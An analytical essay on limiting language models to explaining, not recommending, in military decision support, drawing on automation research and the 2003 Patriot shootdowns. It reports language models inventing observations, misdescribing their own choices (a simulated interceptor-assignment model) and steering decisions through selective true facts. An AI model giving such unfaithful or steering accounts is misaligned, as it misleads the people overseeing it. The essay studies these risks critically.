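# Limiting language models to explanation in military decision support

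## What it means for a model to explain but not decide

Armed forces use decision-support systems, which are software that gathers, analyzes or presents information for a person who makes the decision. Some of these systems now contain large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One proposal for keeping these models safe is to give them an explanation-only role. The model may describe a situation or explain another system's output, but it may not recommend, rank, choose or act, and a person makes every decision. It is unclear whether this limit holds in practice, or whether the explanation itself changes what the person decides.

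An invented case from air defense shows what the limit covers. A radar near a port picks up an aircraft at 6,000 meters, and software opens a track on it, a running record of its position, speed and assigned identity. A classifier, a program that sorts tracks into categories, labels this one hostile with a score of 0.87. A language model then displays three sentences: the aircraft left the civil air corridor four minutes ago, it is descending toward the port, and it has not answered two requests to identify itself. An officer has about ninety seconds to decide whether to fire a missile. All three sentences are true, but the aircraft is an airliner that left the corridor to avoid a thunderstorm and is silent because its transponder, the radio that answers identification requests, has failed.

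The case contains six functions, and the explanation-only role opens just one of them to the language model.

| Function | In the case | Open to the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The radar detects the aircraft and measures its movement | No, though the model may read the data |
| Classifying | The classifier labels the track hostile | No, since picking a label is a choice |
| Explaining | The language model writes three sentences | Yes |
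| Recommending | Nobody does; "engage now" or a ranked list of options would count | No |
| Deciding | The officer fires or holds | No |
| Acting | The launcher carries out the order | No |

The officer here is "in the loop" because no missile is launched without the officer's approval. An officer "on the loop" could only stop a launch that would otherwise go ahead.

Most of these distinctions are easy to enforce, but the one between explaining and recommending is not. None of the three sentences advises the officer to fire, yet anyone who knows the battery's rules can see that together they support firing. A fourth sentence, saying that a thunderstorm lies across the corridor, would have been just as true and just as explanatory. Leaving it out was a choice, and no rule can forbid such choices, because every explanation leaves something out.

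### Explaining another system, or explaining itself

In the case, the classifier and the language model are separate programs. A designer could instead drop the classifier, give the radar data to the language model and have it produce both the label and the reasons. The officer's screen might look the same either way, but an outsider would be able to check very different things.

*SCORE-LM* (Mallick and Choi, 2026) describes a civilian system that diagnoses faults in automotive radar, using separate parts to classify the fault and explain it. A small classifier scores how closely the radar signal resembles each of four known faults (vibration, misalignment, blockage and a degraded receiver). A language model receives the scores and writes maintenance guidance. Because the classifier's choice is separate from the text, Mallick and Choi could check each answer against both the real fault and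 the classifier's choice. Of 75 answers, 62 matched the real fault and 67 matched the classifier's choice. The counts differ because a language model can faithfully pass on a classifier's mistake.

Without extra training of the language model, at least 31 of the 75 answers contained an invented observation, such as a claim about a particular receiver that nobody had measured. After the training, none did, but every answer was one of four stock templates.

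A short mathematical argument in the same work explains part of the difficulty. The classifier computes four scores, *r(x)*, from a recording *x*, and the language model receives only those scores and a question *q*. If two recordings give the same scores, *r(x) = r(x′)*, then any answer *a* is equally probable for both, *p(a | x, q) = p(a | x′, q)*, because the language model has no information about how else the recordings differ. Similarly, in air defense, a model that receives only "hostile, 0.87" has no information that the aircraft left its corridor. It also needs the track data to write its three sentences. But it may then use that data to justify the label when the classifier in fact based the label on something else, perhaps the strength of the radar echo.

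The explainer also has to understand the situation. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tested three language models on facts people use to explain an automated agent's choices, such as which action is best in a given position or which position is a dead end. The tests used seven small simulated tasks, including a slippery grid and a river-crossing puzzle, for which a program could calculate the exact answers. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-size model passed 70%, and a very small one did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker deliberately chose hard cases, so these results are not everyday error rates. Even a model that passes can know the best action and still misreport why another system took it.

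*Large Language Models Can Achieve Explainable and Training-Free One-shot HRRP ATR* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a military example of a model that explains its own output. Chen and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, turn each aircraft's radar profile into a text list of its strongest reflections. They show a language model one example of each of three aircraft types, then ask it which type a new profile matches and why. The best models were right 75.56% of the time on simulated profiles. On real measurements the best reached 57.78%, against 33% for guessing and 55.56% for the best conventional method in the comparison. Chen and colleagues scored only the labels, not the reasons, and with no separate classifier there was no independent result to check the reasons against. On a strict reading, such a model is already outside the explanation-only role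 when it starts to explain, because it has chosen the aircraft's identity.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can report of its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in all five model families tested, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behavior than one a different model had written for the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings, but it does not guarantee that an explanation names the factor that settled a given case.

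### An aid for analysts and an automatic planner

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) designed an offline assistant for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with long technical manuals. The assistant finds up to five relevant passages, and a language model uses them to answer the analyst's question, citing the source. Dantas and colleagues describe the model as "a cognitive support tool, not as a decision maker", and the analyst makes the final decision. The model explains the manuals rather than a machine's verdict on a target, because the system produces no such verdict.

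The pilot study by Dantas and colleagues is small, and no analyst worked with the assistant in it. Four analysts took a ten-question test with only the manual to help them. Three got everything right and one scored 8, in 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes, when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write the short justification that the designers consider essential for auditing, the same model took 20.3 minutes, which removed most of its speed advantage. A smaller model got 5 answers right when it had to justify them, compared with 7 when it didn't. Dantas and colleagues suspect that an early mistake in the written reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer. However, they also changed the model's randomness setting between the two modes, and a difference of two questions out of ten is weak evidence.

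*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes a simulation from the German Aerospace Center in which a language model clearly makes the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigns ten interceptors to ten incoming targets to defend three sites. At each update, a program sends the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, priorities and previous assignment. The model returns a list that pairs every interceptor with a target. Software checks that the list is valid and applies it, and the interceptors steer accordingly until the next update. If the list is malformed, the program asks again, and after repeated failures it falls back on a conventional algorithm. The program never waits for a person. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, none of which maneuvered, within 290 seconds. Conventional methods performed about as well.

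The sample output in that work includes a one-sentence explanation that the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most important threat. But the list above that sentence is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt, so no interceptor changed target. Since the sample is an illustration, it does not show how often the model misdescribes its choices. The software would still have accepted this output, because it reads only the list.

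Autenrieb and Ostermann call their approach suitable for "near-real-time decision support". Dantas and colleagues apply the same term to a tool that looks things up in a manual. A system's name is therefore a poor guide to which of the six functions it performs.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms it usually takes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output. For example, an officer fires at an airliner because the screen reads "hostile", although the airliner's flight plan is open on the next screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as when an officer misses an incoming missile because the classifier did not flag it and the officer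 did not check.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated system's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer who saw the classifier mistake a flock of birds for a drone last week might dismiss a correct warning today. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies in which people could stake a bonus on forecasts by a person or by a statistical model. The model forecast better, but people who had seen it forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

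Overreliance means accepting a machine's output in a case where it is wrong. The term refers to a single outcome, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency. Trusting the classifier may be reasonable if it is right 99 times in 100, but an officer who accepts its wrong label for the airliner has still overrelied on it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias and aversion are distinct, although *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines aversion as the opposite of automation bias, which suggests a single scale from distrust to trust. Strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without the bias need not be averse and may simply use the system well. This distinction matters for judging explanations because three fluent sentences that made officers more trusting in all cases would lead them to accept more correct labels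 and more wrong ones, and an average over all cases could hide the harm.

### Why the limit appeals, and what would make it stable

Supporters of the limit care most about accountability. If a missile hits an airliner, investigators can find the officer who gave the order and ask why. Dantas and colleagues' requirements include human accountability and the ability to trace each answer to a page of doctrine.

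It also makes engineering sense to keep an unpredictable program away from commands, because a garbled sentence on a screen does less direct damage than a garbled list sent to ten interceptors. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot chatbot at length about military uses and got different answers on different days. They concluded that summarizing and drafting text were the most practical applications. But they also found it hard to spot the useless answers "confidently blended in with the useful ones," and that problem applies to explanations too.

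Another hope is that an explanation will make the model's output easier to challenge. The bare label "hostile, 0.87" gives an officer little to dispute. With a three-sentence explanation that makes three claims, the officer can check each claim against the radar picture, or ask what else might make an aircraft leave its corridor.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption that a system preserves human judgment as long as it only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out. They argue that such systems structure the decision before a person starts making it. Their main examples are ranked target lists and strike options, which an explanation-only role would forbid. Their objection applies to this narrower role only if selecting facts can steer an officer much as ranking targets does, which experiments would need to test.

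A stable limit could mean three things. One is that officers who read the explanation decide as they would have without it, or better. If the three-sentence explanation leads more officers to fire on airliners, the limit has failed in this sense, even though the model never recommended anything.

It could also mean that the explanation is true. Its sentences then have to be correct about the aircraft and faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually produced the label. In the invented case, they are correct about the aircraft, but nobody in the control room can tell whether they are faithful. Even a faithful explanation might make the officer's decision worse.

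Finally, stability could mean that institutions keep the role narrow once the system is in service. A small change to the software is enough to add a line that reads "recommend engagement", and the role can also widen in less obvious ways. The language model that Mallick and Choi built names a radar fault, then suggests what to inspect and when to make a correction. Dantas and colleagues plan to have their assistant pull details from an analyst's chats and compile them into standard reconnaissance reports, so its words would reach readers who never saw the conversation.

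## What supervisory control research says about the boundary

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed. Much of their research concerns supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. This research contains the best theoretical case for letting a model explain but not recommend. It also gives several reasons why a person who keeps the authority to decide may still not control the decision.

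### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and no robot could yet work there alone, so having a computer handle short tasks under human supervision was a sensible compromise. An operator might program the arm to unscrew a nut, then take over if the arm jammed. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, based on how much of a task the operator hands over to the computer. For the officer in the air defense case, the levels are as follows.

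| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the officer makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the officer approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the officer vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the officer only on request |
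| 9 | Acts, and informs the officer only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the officer |

The officer is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6, so if a distracted officer does nothing, no launch happens at level 5, but one goes ahead at level 6.

An explaining model fits this scale badly because the scale covers help with choosing and carrying out an action, but not help with understanding the situation. The model offers no options, so it falls at level 1, where the computer gives no help, even though its explanations do help.

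*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The stages are information acquisition (gathering and filtering data), information analysis (combining the data into an assessment), decision selection (choosing an action) and action implementation (carrying it out). In a hospital, software could flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. The hospital could also automate only the first two stages and leave the treatment to a doctor.

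The explanation-only role is like that last arrangement. Most of the model's work is information analysis, though it also filters, picking three facts out of many. It does nothing in the two later stages. But information analysis is a stage of automation like the others. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". A model that only explains still selects data and transforms information.

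The four stages also show that the explanation-only role is stricter than the theory requires. Labeling a track hostile and explaining the label are both information analysis, so the theory gives no reason to allow the second and forbid the first. The important boundary in the theory comes later, between assessing a situation and choosing an action. In air defense, the assessment may largely determine the action. If a battery's rules require the officer to engage any hostile aircraft that descends toward the port, an officer who accepts the label and the explanation has almost nothing left to decide.

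### The evidence for stopping at analysis

The best evidence that this boundary matters comes from research on automation failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps people while it works but hurts them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, with Onnasch as lead author.

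Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation worked at a later stage or at a higher level within a stage. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

While the automation worked, people with more of it performed better (tau = +0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been given more automation did worse (tau = −0.34 across nine experiments). More automation was also associated with a slightly lower workload (tau = −0.24) and a poorer grasp of what was going on, known as situation awareness (tau = −0.29).

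Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyzed information with automation that also helped select an action. Both effects were stronger in this group, with tau rising to +0.68 for normal performance and falling to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed reason is that people who choose an action themselves must first work out the situation, which keeps them ready to take over. If the machine chooses, they can skip that work. An explanation-only model stops just short of helping to select an action, so this reasoning is the strongest theoretical support for the role.

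*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight simulation in which a computer located and identified the target. Pilots who kept control of weapon release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving release to the pilot. The faster responses show that these pilots were more alert, but not that they would notice if the computer identified the wrong target.

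The figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers also ran this comparison after seeing the main results, to look for what might explain them. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

A more basic limit is that the experiments measured breakdowns, in which the machine stops helping and the person knows it. The officer in the air defense case faces a machine that still works and displays three true but misleading sentences. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, for which the evidence was mixed. Of 11 experiments, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The meta-analysis gave no separate figure for awareness at the step from analysis to action.

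It is also unclear whether the lumberjack effect holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerized procedure system, which had one manual version and three with increasing automation. Crews with more automation handled a valve failure no worse than those with less. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor guide to them.

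Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the procedure system kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. They add that the experiment may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These are good objections, but they don't show that the effect holds for professional operators in complex settings, such as air defense crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked such operators and call the question open.

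The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to prefer a model that explains over one that recommends, though laboratory studies of informing and recommending test that comparison more directly. But it found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks, so it does not show that explaining is harmless.

### Why the person may be a poor check

An officer who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are often badly placed to do this. Its examples come from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated a process because they thought people were unreliable, then relied on the same people to step in when the automation failed.

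Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who has only watched a process for months is out of practice when something goes wrong. Understanding the current state of a process also takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

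Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Patriot air defense crews have worked as monitors of this kind.

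An officer who reads explanations and then decides is more active than a monitor, which is an advantage of the explanation-only role. But Bainbridge also discussed computers that advise people, and listed four kinds of advice: on underlying causes, on relative importance, on the available actions and on how to carry them out. An explaining model provides advice on causes. Bainbridge argued that people who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out what to do themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

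Clear explanations may make this worse. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that it needed no thought. An officer who has spent a year reading fluent explanations of why each track is hostile may find it harder to read the radar picture alone when an explanation is wrong. Bainbridge offered this idea as speculation, and it still needs to be tested.

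Some obvious remedies for inattention are weak. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A button marked "I have read the explanation" would probably do no better. Checking can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

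Bainbridge found that people are impressive at solving problems when nobody rushes them, but less effective under time pressure. An analyst with an afternoon to compare a model's explanation with the original images is therefore a much better check than an officer with ninety seconds, even if both read the same explanation.

### How an explanation changes trust

When people cannot check a machine, they have to decide how far to trust it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person could come to harm. This attitude differs from reliance, which is a behavior. Beliefs about a machine shape how much a person trusts it, and that trust, along with workload, time and self-confidence, affects whether the person relies on it.

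Lee and See say that trust in a machine rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). An officer who has seen the classifier get 200 tracks right has performance information. An explanation of how the classifier reached its label gives process information, and operators tend to trust a machine more if they understand its method and it seems to suit the task. However, the officer sees only a description of the method. If a language model invents a sensible method that the classifier did not use, the officer may trust the classifier for a quality it lacks.

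Good explanations could still make trust more accurate. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and specific when it changes with the function or the moment. Suppose the classifier is usually reliable but does badly in heavy rain. An officer who reads in the explanation that today's label depends on a radar echo distorted by rain can doubt the classifier now while still trusting it in general. Lee and See recommend designing for this by showing a machine's intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and by showing how its past performance depended on the situation.

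The form of an explanation can raise trust even when its content gives no reason to. Lee and See describe research in which people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images were more realistic. In another study, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly if it came with detailed pictures. Concrete, well-organized details tend to increase trust, and language models produce them easily. Lee and See also urge care with machines that act as conversational partners, since people may credit them with human qualities. They advise designing for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

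Trust can also reinforce itself, because people check a trusted machine less often, see fewer of its mistakes, and may come to trust it more. An explanation-only model could start this cycle without recommending anything. After fifty good explanations, the officer may barely read the next one. Lee and See's evidence predates language models and comes mostly from other kinds of automation, so it points to a danger but doesn't show how large that danger is for written explanations.

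### The argument for the limit, step by step

The argument for the boundary has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has no authority to act.
2. A person decides whether to fire.
3. Therefore, the model does not determine the outcome.

Engineers can make the first premise true by not connecting the language model to the launcher or to any list of options. The second is true as long as no missile launches without the officer's order. But the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about who has authority and the conclusion is about what causes the result.

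The gap is visible when the aircraft, the radar picture and the officer stay the same and only the text changes. Suppose the officer fires after reading the original three sentences but would hold fire if a fourth mentioned the thunderstorm. The choice of sentences then determines whether the airliner survives, although the officer has full authority throughout.

The argument would work if the officer would make the same decision whichever true facts the model selected. This may hold when the officer already knows the important facts or has time to look them up. But if it always held, the explanations would be useless, because they can improve decisions only by changing some of them. Supporters of the limit therefore need to show instead that the explanations correct more decisions than they spoil, and that officers can recognize when to disregard an explanation. That requires evidence about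 people, which a rule about authority cannot provide.

The original argument is stronger as a point about responsibility. An officer who had a weather map on the next screen and enough time to open it may deserve blame for not looking. Commanders have always relied on what their staff tell them and still answered for their orders. But being able to blame the officer afterwards does not make the airliner safer.

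Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, makes a stronger case against relying on the final decision. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper is about using AI agents to merge data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and other sources. These agents are language models with tools and memory that can plan and carry out tasks. Davidovic argues that the four features that make them useful for this work also displace human judgment.

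Initiative lets an agent send another sensor to look at a target and decide when to ask a person. Interpretation lets it combine a drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy, and decide what the difference between them means. Because agents are goal-oriented, an agent can break an order to keep control of the air over a sector into smaller tasks and reorder them as the situation changes, which may depart from what the commander meant. Dynamic memory lets it treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush, so situations that look the same to an observer can lead to different results.

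Davidovic argues that human judgment must, at minimum, be part of an ordinary explanation of why an outcome happened. As an example of a final decision that falls short of this standard, Davidovic describes a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charges, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the wrongful charge. Davidovic argues that, in the same way, whoever selects and interprets the battlefield data has already exercised the judgment that matters, and a person's signature at the end is "little more than window-dressing".

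Davidovic also considers it insufficient to put a person on the loop to watch the agent. An agent makes too many small choices for anyone to follow in real time, so the person would need another AI system to monitor it. The person would then be judging whether the agents were working properly, not whether the target was lawful.

An explanation-only model fully has only one of the four features, interpretation. It cannot send out sensors or set itself tasks, and it need not remember earlier cases. But the police officer in the prosecutor example needs none of those abilities to do damage. The officer recommends nothing and says only true things, but leaves out one fact. The model in the air defense case does the same when it leaves out the thunderstorm.

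The comparison depends on the prosecutor having no other way to learn about the alibi. An officer who can see the radar picture and the weather is in a better position, if there is time to look. This suggests that explanations are most dangerous when they replace the underlying data, and safer when displayed beside it.

Another objection is that human analysts also choose what commanders see, yet few people conclude that this makes the commanders' judgment empty. Davidovic could answer that a person did the selecting, so human judgment still explains the result. That is a good answer if the concern is responsibility, but it does not show that a machine selects facts less accurately than an analyst, and Davidovic reports no experiment on the point. Davidovic also accepts that human involvement can reduce some risks, such as those from image-recognition systems that identify targets. Davidovic's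 argument is most convincing where a model controls nearly everything the person knows, and it weakens as the person gains other sources.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an explanation could change a decision without adding any information. Suppose the odds that an aircraft near the port is hostile are 1 to 50 before any alert, a probability of about 2%. The classifier then raises an alert. How much the alert should change the officer's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often the alert occurs for hostile aircraft divided by how often it occurs for harmless ones. If the classifier raises an alert for 80% of hostile aircraft and 4% of harmless ones, the ratio is 20. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

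new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the aircraft is hostile are now 20 to 50, a probability of 20/70, or 29%. Even after a fairly good alert, the aircraft is probably harmless because hostile aircraft are so rare.

Now the language model explains the alert. What the officer should believe next depends on what the explanation adds.

| What the officer reads | Likelihood ratio used | Odds of hostile | Probability of hostile |
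|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 20 | 20 to 50 | 29% |
| An explanation that restates the alert, understood as such | 1 | 20 to 50 | 29% |
| The same explanation, mistaken for new evidence | 5 | 100 to 50 | 67% |
| An explanation that exposes a weak basis for the alert | 0.25 | 5 to 50 | 9% |

If the explanation only restates the alert, it is equally likely to appear whether the alert is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability should stay at 29%. An officer who treats it as independent evidence with a ratio of 5 will reach 67%. If this officer fires whenever the probability is above 50%, the explanation has changed the decision from holding to firing without adding any information about the aircraft.

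Among 5,100 aircraft, 100 would be hostile and 5,000 harmless. The classifier would raise 80 correct alerts and 200 false ones. An officer who reads a restatement after each alert and concludes each time that the aircraft is 67% likely to be hostile would expect about 187 of the 280 aircraft to be hostile, when only 80 are. More generally, explanations that make a well-informed officer more confident in some alerts must make the officer less confident in others, because the number of hostile aircraft stays the same.

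An explanation that reveals the real basis of an alert can do this. Suppose some alerts depend mainly on a missing transponder reply, and these make up 20% of the correct alerts but 80% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Of the 280 alerts, 16 correct ones and 160 false ones have this weak basis, so an officer who learns that an alert is one of them should lower the probability that it is correct to 9%. Of the other 104 alerts, 64 are correct, so for those the officer should raise it to 62%. The explanation makes the same classifier more useful because the officer can tell its stronger alerts from its weaker ones.

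Most real explanations would mix evidence the classifier has already used with evidence it has not. The statement that the aircraft left its corridor is new evidence if the classifier never used the flight path. If the classifier did use it, the alert already reflects that fact, and an officer who adds it again counts it twice. The officer cannot tell from the statement which is the case. To weigh it correctly, the officer has to know which facts produced the label, and only a faithful explanation provides that.

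## What air defense accidents show

Air defense crews have acted on machine-made labels for decades, and investigators have published detailed accounts of several occasions when a crew shot down the wrong aircraft. The systems involved displayed symbols, numbers and short codes, not written explanations. But in the best-documented cases people had the authority to hold fire or abort, so these accidents show how well that authority protects against errors by the machine or by the people reading it.

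The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Armed forces call such a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado had just begun its descent when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that one was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend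 or foe (IFF) request and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The label was wrong because the criteria behind it were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria once it started to descend. Its IFF equipment had also failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

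The crew lacked information that could have exposed the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

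Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their failure to answer identification friend or foe (IFF) requests, so the missing reply was not additional evidence for the hostile label. The board did not report whether anyone in the crew treated it as additional evidence.

The crew complied with the rules for self-defense, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Yet the board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) gives an approximate timeline in which the radar detected the aircraft before its descent and the computer labeled it a missile only afterwards. The aircraft's earlier flight was therefore a possible clue that it was not a missile.

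American investigators emphasized the failed transponder, which US Central Command said had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board counted the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and flight route planning.

### The F/A-18

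The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake like the first (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the accidents.

Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, or in automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

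In early April, this arrangement failed in four steps:

1. Interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, not to begin one.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
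4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, where there was no missile, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The collision killed the pilot.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby arrangement left the decisive step to a person, but that person thought the decision would come later.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired on an F/A-18.

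### Training to trust the system

Hawley counts two fratricides among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful, and two of friendly aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements. Ding includes a case in which an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after noticing that its radar had locked on to the aircraft.

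By the count of 11 launches, ten followed the label "ballistic missile", which was right in nine cases. The other launch, against the Tornado, followed the label "anti-radiation missile". Crews could infer little about the reliability of one label from a good record with the other, but the Army taught them to trust the system as a whole.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success", but found three weaknesses behind the fratricides. Encrypted IFF worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

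The match was poor. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 batteries in the region, friendly aircraft could have come under a Patriot radar as many as 2.5 million times. Even if the system had mistaken only one in a million of these encounters for an attack, it would have made two or three mistakes.

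Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft are common and tracks are often ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army very confident in it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

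In 2004 the general in charge of air defense training at Fort Bliss asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Bainbridge, thought people were poorly suited to this kind of monitoring, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for it would look like.

US rules did require "positive human control" over such systems, much as later policy requires human judgment over the use of force. Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the phrase and it had little effect. Developers and commanders could declare the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

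Accounts disagree about how much the crews did in 2003. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley mainly blames automatic mode. For the F/A-18, Hawley's detailed account leaves little doubt that the batteries would fire without further approval. The Tornado case is less clear. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide, which fits semi-automatic mode but does not rule out automatic mode. Its summary also describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning without a direct link to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which readers could easily mistake for automatic firing.

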